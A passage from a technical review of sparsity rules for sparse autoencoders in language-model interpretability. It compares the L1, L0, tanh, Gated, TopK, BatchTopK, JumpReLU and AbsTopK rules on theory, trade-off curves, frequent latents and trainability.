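This is hard thresholding with λ = σ² log((1 − π)/π). If σ = 0.1 and π = 0.01, the logarithm is about 4.6 and the threshold about 0.30. A reading of 0.8 stays 0.8, whereas soft thresholding with the same cutoff would return 0.5. (Readings above 1 become 1, because the slab ends there.)

The count does not depend on the slab being flat. If active values have some other density ρ, the negative logarithm of the prior for a whole code is, up to a constant,

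‖z‖₀ log((1 − π)/π) − Σ log ρ(zᵢ), summed over the active latents

The ‖z‖₀ term comes from the spike alone, which expresses the theory's claim that most features are absent from any one input. L0 is therefore more closely connected to superposition theory than L1 is.

If active values instead follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5, one of the alternatives that Elhage and colleagues considered natural, the slab adds an L1 penalty through the sum over active latents. With the same noise and the same π, the best rule then sets readings below about 0.30 to zero and subtracts 0.02 from the rest, so 0.8 becomes 0.78. The penalty is therefore either purely L0 or L0 with a little L1, depending on assumptions that the theory leaves open.

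### The same argument for groups of latents

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, proved a version of this result for features that need more than one direction. The orientation of a curve in an image, for example, takes at least two numbers to represent as a position on a circle. In their model, each feature has a block of b latents. All of them are zero with probability 1 − π, and otherwise the block's code lies anywhere in a ball of radius R with equal density. For a known dictionary and Gaussian noise, the MAP estimate minimises

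½‖h − Dz‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log(V(1 − π)/π)

where V is the volume of the ball. The proof is short. Each inactive block adds log(1 − π) to the log prior, each active block adds log π − log V, and the Gaussian noise supplies the squared error. With one latent per block, the number of active blocks is L0. Fel and colleagues describe the result as the block version of a classical link between on/off priors and L0 penalties. They also note that a Gaussian slab would keep the selection term and add a penalty on the squared size of active blocks.

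This proof does not require different blocks to be at right angles, so the penalty on the count still applies under superposition, even if the simple threshold does not.

A problem with the MAP criterion is that its threshold depends, through the volume V, on the units used to measure the features. Measuring the toy model's features on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, and scaling the noise to match, leaves the data the same but lowers the density of the slab from 1 to 0.1 and moves the threshold from 0.30 to 0.37 in the original units. This happens because the derivation compares the probability that the feature is exactly zero with the density at one particular positive value, and a density depends on the units.

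One can avoid this by asking whether the feature is more likely to be present than absent. For the same σ and π, this test gives a threshold of about 0.35 in any units. At the MAP threshold of 0.30, the feature has only about a 20% probability of being present.

### Directions that overlap

The step from an L0 penalty to a threshold on each latent is exact when the directions have length 1 and lie at right angles. In that case,

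½‖h − c − Dz‖² = ½‖Dᵀ(h − c) − z‖² + a constant

so the problem splits into one small problem per latent, and a single proximal step solves it. Under superposition the directions are not all at right angles, so the problem does not split, and finding the best code is again the NP-hard search over combinations of latents.

In the earlier example of two directions with a cosine of 0.5, only feature 1 was present, but the readings were 0.8 and 0.4. A hard threshold of 0.30 keeps both, so the false activation is 0.4 instead of the 0.1 that soft thresholding left. The exact solution of the L0 problem is (0.8, 0), which rebuilds the input perfectly with one latent, but the encoder cannot find it by processing each reading separately.

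Zhu and colleagues' step size of 1 is also hard to justify when directions overlap. The standard guarantee for the proximal gradient method requires a step no larger than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. Their autoencoders have 16 latents per dimension, so if the directions have length 1, that eigenvalue is at least 16 and the step can be at most 1/16. Training may find weights that compensate, but the guarantee does not cover the resulting encoder.

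Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* that training cannot remove the difficulty altogether. Their model has binary features and Gaussian noise. If at least one other feature's direction is neither parallel nor perpendicular to that of feature i, no function of a single projection, w·h + b, gives the exact probability for every h that feature i is present.

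A two-feature example shows why. The evidence for feature 1 is the reading d₁·h when feature 2 is clearly absent, but d₁·h − d₁·d₂ when feature 2 is clearly present, because feature 2 then accounts for part of the reading. Since the right correction depends on the other feature, a fixed projection cannot always make it. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold. It does not cover TopK, where whether a latent stays active depends on all the other pre-activations, but this does not make TopK exact.

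Repeating the step can greatly reduce error when the data fit the model. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. An encoder with a single step had a squared error of 0.318, while one that repeated a learned version of the step five times had an error of 0.001.

Overlap also affects the σ in the formula. The toy model has no noise, but interference from other active features acts somewhat like noise. With 1,000 features, each active on 1% of inputs, and random directions in about 330 dimensions, the interference on any one reading has a standard deviation of about 0.1 when ten features are active. With five active, it falls to 0.07 and the formula gives a threshold of 0.21; with sixteen active, the threshold is 0.38. If interference is the source of the noise,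 a single threshold is too high for some inputs and too low for others.

### The most probable value or the average value

The derivation also depends on choosing the most probable code. The estimate of each feature with the smallest expected squared error is instead the posterior mean, the average of all possible values weighted by their probability given the reading. For the toy prior with σ = 0.1 and π = 0.01, the estimates compare as follows.

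| Reading | Probability that the feature is present | Posterior mean | Hard threshold at 0.30 | Soft threshold at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2% | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 30% | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 54% | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 88% | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | over 99% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | over 99% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The posterior mean rises smoothly instead of jumping. For strong readings it is close to hard thresholding, which is a point in favour of L0 over L1, but near the threshold it takes intermediate values. It is also never exactly zero, so a code made of posterior means would have every latent at least slightly active. Features are sparse under superposition theory, but the theory does not require estimates of them to be sparse. A researcher who wants to read the code has a good reason to prefer exact zeros, though that reason comes from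 the autoencoder's purpose.

### Rare features need higher thresholds

The formula gives each feature a threshold that depends on how often it is active. With σ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.21 for a feature active on 10% of inputs, 0.30 at 1%, 0.37 at 0.1% and 0.43 at 0.01%. A rare feature needs stronger evidence because noise produces more false readings for every true one. All features in the toy model are equally frequent, so one λ is enough there. Vafaii and colleagues note that the features autoencoders extract from language models vary widely in frequency.

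JumpReLU seems well suited to this because every latent has its own threshold. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses such separate thresholds, but its loss has a single λ for all latents. If a latent does not overlap with any other and reproduces its reading u when active, each activation removes ½u² of error and adds λ to the loss. The threshold that minimises the loss is then √(2λ), whether the feature is rare or common. To follow the derivation, the loss would need a separate coefficient for each latent, λᵢ = σ² log((1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ), and somebody would have to estimate πᵢ while the latents are still changing. The usual JumpReLU loss therefore matches the derivation only if all features are about equally frequent.

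### A fixed number of active latents

TopK agrees less well with the toy model. In the proximal derivation, its penalty is zero for every code with at most k active latents and infinite for every other code. In the toy data, the number of active features varies from input to input. With 1,000 features, each active with probability 1%, the number averages 10 with a standard deviation of about 3.1, and it equals 10 on only about one input in eight. About a quarter of inputs have fewer than 7 active features or more than 13.

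Even if an encoder ranked every present feature above every absent one, TopK with k = 10 would leave out an average of 1.25 active features per input, because some inputs have more than ten. It would also fill an average of 1.25 places per input with noise, because other inputs have fewer than ten. A larger k would leave out fewer features but let in more noise. Superposition theory itself requires only that few features are active, so it is consistent with a fixed number, but TopK conflicts with the toy model's assumption that features are independent.

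BatchTopK largely removes this conflict. In a batch of 4,096 inputs, the size Bussmann and colleagues used, the total number of active features would average 40,960 with a standard deviation of about 200, or half a percent, so a cap on the total fits the toy data almost exactly, unlike a cap on each input.

BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest values in a batch, which is the same as keeping every value above one shared cutoff. If that cutoff is θ, an L0 penalty with λ = θ²/2 selects the same values. BatchTopK thus applies an L0 penalty, but the researcher doesn't have to choose λ. When batches are large, the cutoff varies little between them, so a fixed threshold can replace it after training. Because all latents share this threshold, BatchTopK accommodates rare features no better than a single λ does.

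Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents in a trained autoencoder ranged from one on some inputs to more than 80 on others. Many of the lowest counts came from the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. They took this variation as support for their view that TopK's fixed number is too restrictive. The autoencoder clearly benefits from being able to vary the number, but these are counts of latents, and nobody knows how many true features each input has.

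TopK does have one advantage over a shared threshold. Its cutoff rises on inputs with many strong readings, as it should if interference is the main source of noise.

### Should latents be allowed to go negative?

All the rules so far keep latents at zero or above. Classical sparse coding has no such restriction, and Zhu and colleagues argue that the restriction harms sparse autoencoders. Some concepts have opposite ends, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. A single direction could represent both ends, with the sign showing which one is present, but a non-negative autoencoder needs two latents with opposite directions. If the penalty still allows at most k active latents but drops the condition z ≥ 0, its proximal operator keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. Zhu and colleagues call this rule AbsTopK, and in their illustration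 one latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman".

They trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on four language models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error in most settings. Across six benchmark scores at each of eight layers, it was best in 40 of 48 comparisons and tied in one. It was best in all 16 comparisons on two benchmarks that switch off selected latents and measure whether the intended concept disappears while others remain. At one layer of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised a safety score from 17.0 to 81.3, while a general-knowledge score fell from 77.3 to 75.9. With TopK, the scores after steering were 78.2 and 75.2.

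Other groups have only partly confirmed this. On the artificial data of Nelson and colleagues, AbsTopK reduced the squared error from 0.447 to 0.318, but that data had positive and negative feature values, so a non-negative code could not have fitted it well. On real activations, AbsTopK had a higher error than TopK, at 0.177 against 0.166 for the language model Pythia-160M and 0.235 against 0.217 for the vision model DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the training procedure explains the difference from the original results. AbsTopK also scored lower on both benchmarks that it had won in every comparison by Zhu and colleagues. It did make the dictionaries more reproducible, with matched directions between training runs on Pythia-160M having an average cosine of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for TopK.

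Feature values in the toy model are never negative, and at moderate sparsity the model represents some pairs of unrelated features in opposite directions. An autoencoder with signed latents could represent such a pair compactly with one latent, positive for one feature and negative for the other. A researcher would be wrong to interpret the two signs as opposite meanings.

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence of this. They built a signed version of the Gated autoencoder and tested it on the outputs of three kinds of component in each of two language models. With half as many latents, it reconstructed activations about as well as the ordinary version, and far fewer of its latents were dead. AbsTopK, which they also tested, had almost no dead latents at most sites, but half were dead at one attention layer with k = 64. Judges who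 did not know which method had produced a latent then looked for opposite meanings in each latent's two directions. They rarely found any, for the new method or for the alternatives. One latent that did look two-sided responded in one direction to "Parent Revolution" and in the other to media that Rupert Murdoch owns. Changing a signed latent's value still pushed the model's behaviour in both directions. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that signed latents mainly save capacity.

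## The case that the rules were chosen by trade-off curves

Researchers were using TopK and JumpReLU before Zhu and colleagues derived them from sparse coding. This suggests a third view, that researchers sought sparse codes because of superposition theory but chose the rule by experiment. Each new rule caught on because it reconstructed activation vectors more accurately than its predecessor with the same number of active latents. The researchers who introduced the rules mostly gave this reason themselves.

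### How to make and read a trade-off curve

Reconstruction error alone is a poor basis for comparing autoencoders, because keeping more latents active usually lowers it. Researchers therefore train several autoencoders with the same sparsity rule and dictionary size but different values of λ or k. They plot each autoencoder's reconstruction quality against its average L0, and the line through the points is the trade-off curve for that rule. One rule is a Pareto improvement over another if it gives better reconstructions at every L0.

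There are two common measures of reconstruction quality. The first is the squared error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation vector. The second is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the reconstructions replace its own activation vectors. Some papers convert the second to "loss recovered", a scale on which 1 means the predictions are no worse and 0 means they are as bad as when zeros replace the activation vectors.

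The loss-recovered metric can make an autoencoder look better than it is. The largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI recovered 98.2% of the loss of GPT-4. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

Each point on a curve is a separate autoencoder with its own dictionary, and changing the sparsity of one trained autoencoder doesn't reproduce the curve. When Gao and colleagues raised k after training, the error fell a little and then grew much larger.

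### The tanh penalty

An early attempt to improve on L1 shows that a better curve was not always enough. In February 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described a new penalty in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes. They wanted to avoid shrinkage, so they replaced the L1 penalty with

P(z) = (A/B) Σ tanh(Bzᵢ)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. For weak latents the penalty has slope A, like an L1 penalty with weight A, but for strong latents it is almost flat. With A = 1 and B = 4, the penalty is 0.095 for a latent with a value of 0.1, 0.25 for a value of 1, and still 0.25 for a value of 3. The L1 penalties would be 0.1, 1 and 3. The tanh penalty is therefore close to an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount for each active latent.

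The new penalty was a Pareto improvement in L0 and loss recovered, "often by a wide margin". But the latents were much harder to interpret. Many more latents than under L1 were active on a large share of inputs, and the most frequent were active on over 10%. The researchers varied A and B widely and tried small changes to the autoencoder, but set the method aside when the frequent latents remained.

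They had no firm explanation. One idea was that L1 works partly because it penalises strong activations, which tanh barely does. The simplest form of this idea predicts that a heavy enough tanh penalty would remove the frequent latents, but it didn't.

The episode supports the view that researchers chose the rules by experiment, though they judged the results by more than the trade-off curve. Anthropic tried tanh to fix a measured problem and dropped it because the latents were hard to interpret. Tanh should have appealed to anyone choosing by theory, since it approximates L0, which fits superposition theory better than L1 does.

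### Gated and TopK autoencoders

Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the L1 penalty but applied it only to the choice of active latents, not to their sizes. Their Gated autoencoder computes two numbers for each latent, a gate gᵢ and a magnitude mᵢ:

zᵢ = ReLU(mᵢ) if gᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The two numbers use the same encoder direction and differ only in scale and offset, so the encoder is hardly larger than before. The loss has three parts:

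‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ ReLU(gᵢ) + ‖h − ĥ_gate‖²

The middle term, an L1 penalty, applies only to the gates. Because a gate is either open or closed, the reconstruction error gives it no gradient. The last term supplies one by training the positive gate values to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, through a frozen copy of the decoder. The penalty therefore shrinks the gate values without shrinking the magnitudes that the autoencoder outputs.

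Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and L1 autoencoders on a one-layer language model, five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. A Gated autoencoder takes up to 50% more compute to train, so they gave the L1 autoencoders 50% larger dictionaries. The Gated autoencoders still had a better trade-off curve at every site, and they typically needed about half as many active latents for similar reconstructions.

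Raters then judged whether 150 latents from Pythia and 192 from Gemma were interpretable, answering yes, no or maybe without knowing which method had produced each latent. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, a difference too small to rule out chance.

The team had not worked its way to this design from a theory of features. In a forum comment, Rajamanoharan recalled that another sparsity penalty had already reduced shrinkage and improved loss recovered at low L0, "but then we hit upon Gated SAEs which looked even better". (SAE is the usual abbreviation for sparse autoencoder.)

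In a June 2024 paper, Gao and colleagues gave four reasons for using TopK. It removes the need for L1, which they called an imperfect approximation of L0 and a cause of shrinkage. It lets the researcher set L0 directly. It gives a better trade-off curve than L1, and the gap grows with the size of the autoencoder. It sets small activations to zero, which makes the remaining ones easier to interpret. None of these reasons depends on how a network stores features in superposition.

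On GPT-2 Small with 32,768 latents, TopK had a better trade-off curve than L1 and than ProLU, an earlier rule with a trained threshold, and was about level with Gated. When the researchers used 131,072 latents and measured harm to the model's predictions instead of squared error, TopK was the best of the four. They also used simple text rules to match the patterns that activate each latent. These rules caught more than 1.5 times as many of the true activations for TopK latents as for L1 latents, with only slightly more false alarms.

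The scaling runs went up to 16 million latents on GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues fitted the squared error, measured relative to guessing the average, with

error = exp(α + βₖ log k + βₙ log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

where n is the number of latents, α = −0.50, βₖ = 0.26, βₙ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. For k = 32, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 with 131,072 latents and 0.30 with 16.8 million. It never falls below 0.20, because the second term does not depend on n. Going from k = 32 to k = 128 at the larger size lowers the error to about 0.23. Dictionary size can thus matter as much as sparsity, so a comparison of two rules is fair only if the dictionaries are the same size or took the same compute to train.

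Gao and colleagues did not treat the trade-off curve as the final goal. They pointed out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly with only one active latent, by having a direction for every possible vector. Its curve would be ideal, but it would reveal no structure.

### Anthropic's comparison

Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly tested the new rules in the June 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Tanh had improved the curves but made the latents less readable, and they wanted to know whether the new rules did the same. They confirmed that Gated and TopK had similar curves, both much better than L1's even though Anthropic had spent less effort tuning them. They also counted the latents that were active often.

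| Rule | Average L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |

TopK had more latents that fired very frequently than L1 did, even at about half the L0. Gated had slightly fewer latents with firing frequencies above 1% than L1 at nearly the same L0, but almost 14 times as many above 0.1%.

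Next, Cunningham and Conerly scored 100 latents without knowing which autoencoder each came from. One score from 1 to 5 measured how consistently a latent responded to the same pattern, and another measured how complex the pattern was. They found no discernible difference between the rules. But they had left out the weakest activations, because these looked so different under Gated and TopK that they would have revealed the method. The test therefore did not cover the range where the rules differ most. It also included few latents from each autoencoder, so it could only have detected a large difference.

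An automatic test on 200 to 250 latents from each of four autoencoders gave a similar result. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations. The predictions were as accurate for a TopK autoencoder with k = 20 and for one Gated autoencoder as for an L1 autoencoder with far worse reconstructions.

The very frequent latents remained a concern at high L0. With k = 100, dozens were active on more than one token in ten, and most seemed uninterpretable. With k = 20 and a large dictionary, the researchers judged the frequent latents acceptable. They concluded that methods that reduce shrinkage commonly produce frequent latents, and that the tanh penalty "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least for large dictionaries and sparse codes.

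Anthropic had rejected tanh for a fault that it later found, to some degree, in the rules it accepted. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) makes that rejection look even more doubtful. In JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and in TopK autoencoders, it found that many latents active on more than 10% of tokens represent something meaningful.

### JumpReLU and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues themselves thought it would be better to limit the average number of active latents than to fix the number for every token. The next two rules both limit the average.

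DeepMind's *Jumping Ahead* aims to train on L0 itself. It compares JumpReLU with Gated and TopK at three places in each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. Each autoencoder had 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. At a given L0, JumpReLU consistently harmed the model's predictions less than Gated did, and it did at least as well as TopK, often slightly better. The paper calls JumpReLU a "mild improvement", partly because it is also more efficient to train.

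Five people rated 405 latents from 81 autoencoders with average L0s near 20, 75 and 150. Latents from all three rules received similar ratings. In a larger automatic test of 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders, the differences between rules were small compared with the differences between latents of the same rule.

JumpReLU and TopK again had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated. The paper reports that these were always fewer than 0.06% of the dictionary, but this understates how often they appear. In a dictionary of 131,000, 0.06% would be about 79 latents, which together would account for about eight or more active latents on an average token. A random sample from the dictionary would almost never include one, so the rating studies provide little evidence about them.

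The DeepMind team also raised the possibility that frequent latents make JumpReLU's curve better than Gated's. If a changed penalty removed those latents, JumpReLU's curve might fall back towards Gated's. In that case, Gated could be close to the best that an autoencoder without such latents can do.

Bussmann and colleagues introduced BatchTopK at the end of 2024 because they considered TopK's fixed number of active latents per input too restrictive. They trained autoencoders with 3,072 to 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small and with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B, setting k to 16, 32 or 64.

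On both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK generally reconstructed activation vectors more accurately than TopK and harmed predictions less. On GPT-2 Small, it also beat JumpReLU on both measures at all three sparsity levels. On Gemma 2 2B, its squared error was lower than JumpReLU's at all three levels, but it harmed predictions less only at k = 16, so at k = 32 and 64 the best rule depended on the measure plotted.

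This comparison may also depend on training length. Bussmann and colleagues trained on 1 billion tokens, an eighth as many as the DeepMind team. They did not test whether people could interpret the latents, but expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK's because the methods are similar. The evidence that researchers chose a rule for its trade-off curve is therefore clearest for BatchTopK.

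### Giving up part of the curve

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind changed the L0 penalty even though the change made the trade-off curve slightly worse. They started from the fact that L0 allows frequent latents. The average L0 is the sum of all the pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which latent i is active, so ten latents that are each active on 1% of inputs add the same amount to the penalty as one latent active on 10%. If the frequent latent reduces the error more, the L0 penalty does not discourage using it instead of the ten rarer ones.

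The team added a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

λ Σ (pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀)

The constant p₀ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With p₀ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the penalty is 0.11 for the ten rare latents combined and 0.20 for the single frequent one.

On Gemma 2 9B, this removed nearly all the very frequent latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstructions became slightly worse at a given L0, as the team expected, "since we are no longer optimising for L0 directly". They still compared well with TopK and Gated reconstructions, so JumpReLU's advantage does not seem to come entirely from frequent latents.

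Smith and colleagues also changed their interpretability score to weight each latent by its frequency. The usual average counts every latent equally, so an autoencoder could score well with thousands of readable but rare latents while a few unreadable ones accounted for most of the reconstruction. On the new score, the new penalty tended to do better than plain L0, although Gated did best at low L0. They were unsure whether the penalty had solved the problem or had only split each frequent latent into several rarer ones that were just as hard to read.

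In the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a reader objected that the new penalty term had no principled basis and could push the dictionary away from any real features that are common. One of the researchers answered that machine learning has a long history of ad hoc training methods that work surprisingly well, provided the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader accepted this but doubted that automatic interpretability scores do that.

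This answer is the clearest defence of choosing rules by experiment, and it depends on a good evaluation. Smith and colleagues themselves no longer thought the trade-off curve was good enough. They found that simple linear classifiers detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoders, and they recommended "much less" work on improving the curve.

### Which rules released autoencoders use

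Large collections of trained autoencoders matter because many researchers use them instead of training their own. *Gemma Scope* uses JumpReLU because it was "a slight Pareto improvement" and lets the number of active latents vary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, gave the same first reason for using JumpReLU on the Gemma 3 models, but they replaced the penalty with

λ (2/L*) (‖z‖₀ − L*)²

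where L* is the L0 they wanted. They added a second penalty on frequent latents, which eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, training also used a Matryoshka loss, which requires the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activation vector without the rest.

As written, with a target of 50, the squared penalty is the same for an input with 30 active latents as for one with 70. Superposition theory gives no reason to penalise a code for having too few active latents. The penalty is meant to reach a chosen L0 reliably.

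Other groups use other rules. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's collection of sparse autoencoders for seven of its language models, uses TopK with k = 50 or 100 and gives no argument for TopK over the alternatives. *A bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a smaller release, uses BatchTopK because the original work on Matryoshka autoencoders did.

The recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) brings back the tanh penalty and combines it with JumpReLU. The researchers said they had not tested all of their choices extensively. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* says that few people probably use DeepMind's version of JumpReLU, because it is hard to train.

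Published trade-off curves explain the early choices better than the later ones, because several rules had similar curves by 2024. None of those rules had become standard by 2026. Many of the choices that the curves don't explain seem to have depended on precedent, convenience and control over frequent latents.

### Was L0 the goal all along?

A defender of theory can reply that the experiments only compared ways of reaching a goal that theory had already set, since L1 began as a substitute for counting active latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues said that the intention had always been to get the best reconstruction at a given L0. On this account, researchers used the curves to find better approximations to the same goal.

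The reply explains why nearly everyone put L0 on the axis, but that choice also favours some rules over others. The earlier example can illustrate this. It has two inputs, with pre-activations (3.0, 1.2, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.3, 0.1), and dictionary directions of length 1 at right angles.

| Rule | Active latents | L1 of both codes | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.5 from every value | 3 | 3.6 | 1.01 |
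| Keep values above 0.5 unchanged | 3 | 5.1 | 0.26 |
| Keep values above 2 unchanged | 1 | 3.0 | 2.51 |

With three active latents, the hard threshold has about a quarter of the soft threshold's error. But if the L1 of the codes is capped at 3.6, the hard threshold can keep only the value 3.0, and its error is about two and a half times the soft threshold's. Under these conditions, hard thresholding always gives the lowest error for a given L0, and soft thresholding gives the lowest for a given L1. A curve with L0 on its axis will therefore tend to favour rules that control L0 directly, whether or not their latents match the network's features better.

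In the discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the JumpReLU team said that replacing the L0 penalty with L1 gave worse trade-off curves, not significantly better than those of Gated SAEs. This fits the explanation above, since the jump alone was not enough to put JumpReLU ahead.

The choice of axis can't fully explain the newer rules' better results. Gated autoencoders train with an L1 penalty and still had better curves than plain L1 autoencoders. The newer rules also did better at preserving the language model's predictions, although none of the autoencoders in these comparisons were trained to do that. And L0 is a more sensible axis than L1 for someone who wants to read the codes, because each active latent is one more thing to interpret.

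The reply explains less well why researchers sometimes turned away from L0. Anthropic dropped tanh even though it approximated L0 and improved the curve, and DeepMind accepted a slightly worse curve to get rid of frequent latents. Neither decision would make sense if the only goal were a low L0 at a given error. Both teams were also judging whether the latents looked like plausible features. Superposition theory requires that few features be active at once, but it does not otherwise restrict how often a feature may be active.

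The theory also doesn't determine which L0 to aim for in a real language model. *Gemma Scope 2* includes autoencoders for the same layer with L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. A trade-off curve can rank the rules at each target, but it gives no reason to prefer one target over another.

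## The case that the rules were chosen because they could be trained

Putting L0, the number of active latents, in the loss would penalize active latents directly, but gradient descent has trouble minimizing a count. It adjusts each parameter according to how the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly, and a slight change almost never alters a count. On this view, each sparsity rule is a way around that problem, and researchers adopted the rules they knew how to train.

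### Why L0 gives no gradient

With pre-activations of (3.0, 1.2, 0.4) and a threshold of 1, two latents are active, so L0 is 2. Raising the threshold to 1.1 leaves L0 at 2, but at 1.2 it drops to 1. The derivative of L0 with respect to the threshold is zero except at jumps like this one, where it doesn't exist. The same is true of the reconstruction error, because the threshold affects it only by switching latents on and off.

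With ordinary derivatives, training would never change a JumpReLU autoencoder's thresholds, and λ would have no effect at any size. Because the reconstruction error changes smoothly with the values of the active latents, the encoder and decoder would still improve, but only at reconstruction.

### L1 and the risk of an early penalty

The L1 penalty on an active latent has a derivative of λ, whatever the latent's size. *Jumping Ahead* describes this useful gradient as L1's advantage over L0.

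The gradient can do harm early in training, when the directions are still random. Suppose a feature is present with strength 1, and a latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with it. Raising the latent from zero lowers the squared error at a rate of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If λ is 0.3, the penalty rises faster than the error falls, so training pushes the latent back to zero. If the cosine were 0.9, the error would fall at a rate of 1.8 and the latent would easily stay active. A latent is dead once its pre-activation is negative on every input, because the ReLU then always outputs zero and the latent gets no gradient from either the error or the penalty.

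The two common remedies for dead latents are resampling, which gives them new weights from time to time, and warm-up, which starts with a small λ and raises it gradually. Gao and colleagues used resampling for their L1 autoencoders on GPT-2 Small and a warm-up over the first 5% of training on GPT-4. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) raised λ over the first third of training in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of artificial activation vectors with known features, and had no trouble with dead L1 latents. Better training can therefore fix dead latents, but not shrinkage, which remains even at the exact minimum of the L1 loss.

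### TopK and the latents it leaves out

TopK has no sparsity penalty to differentiate. The researcher fixes L0, so training only has to lower the reconstruction error. If a latent is among the k largest, its output equals its pre-activation and the gradient passes through unchanged. Every other latent has zero output and zero gradient.

This gradient does not reflect the jump in error when one latent replaces another in the top k. With k = 1 and pre-activations of 0.90 and 0.89, the second latent might reconstruct the input better, but training adjusts only the first. TopK therefore does not address the zero-gradient problem, but training still works well in practice for latents that are selected often enough.

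A latent that is outside the top k on every input never changes, while the others keep improving. When Gao and colleagues took no countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. They also cite an Anthropic autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Dead latents waste compute and raise the error because fewer latents are left to reconstruct the input.

Their main remedy is an auxiliary loss called AuxK. The training program flags a latent as dead if it has not been active for some number of tokens, typically 10 million. For each input, the program computes the error that the ordinary reconstruction leaves, e = h − ĥ. It then takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses their decoder directions to build an approximation ê of that error. The loss gains the term

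α‖e − ê‖², with α usually 1/32

This gives the dead latents a gradient that trains them to reconstruct what the live ones don't. Once a latent's pre-activation is large enough to enter the top k, it trains normally again. AuxK adds about 10% to the computation. Gao and colleagues also start each latent with its encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead.

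Even with the auxiliary loss, BatchTopK autoencoders in *SynthSAEBench* had more dead latents when the codes were very sparse, with an average L0 of 15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these latents still fired occasionally, and suspect that training had settled into a poor solution.

### BatchTopK's change of rule after training

BatchTopK passes gradients the same way and uses the same auxiliary loss, but it selects the largest activations across the whole batch. If a researcher kept this rule after training, the code for a sentence would depend on the other texts in the batch. With a single token in the batch, the rule would reduce to TopK and activate exactly k latents.

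Bussmann and colleagues avoid both problems by switching to a fixed threshold after training. If the smallest values kept in three batches are 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, the threshold is their average, 1.0. The pre-activations (3.0, 1.2, 0.4) now always give the code (3.0, 1.2, 0). Nothing enforces k any longer, so the average L0 stays close to k only on text similar to that used to estimate the threshold.

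Such a swap can hurt performance. Gao and colleagues tried a range of fixed thresholds on ordinary TopK autoencoders. The results matched TopK's as long as the average L0 stayed below the k used in training, and were worse above it. The change should affect BatchTopK less, because in large batches its cutoff is already nearly constant during training.

The researcher measures this threshold after training. Gradient descent never adjusts it to reduce the error.

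### Training JumpReLU through the jump

Training adjusts JumpReLU's thresholds, so it needs a gradient for them. The step function H(u − θ) is 1 when the pre-activation u is above the threshold θ and 0 otherwise. A latent's value is u × H(u − θ), and L0 is the sum of H(u − θ) over all latents.

The solution is straight-through estimation. The autoencoder computes its codes and loss with the real step function, but the gradient calculation uses a substitute wherever the true derivative would be zero. Researchers use the same trick to train networks with low-precision weights, and *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (2025) calls it "an empirically effective heuristic". For JumpReLU, there is also an argument for why it should work.

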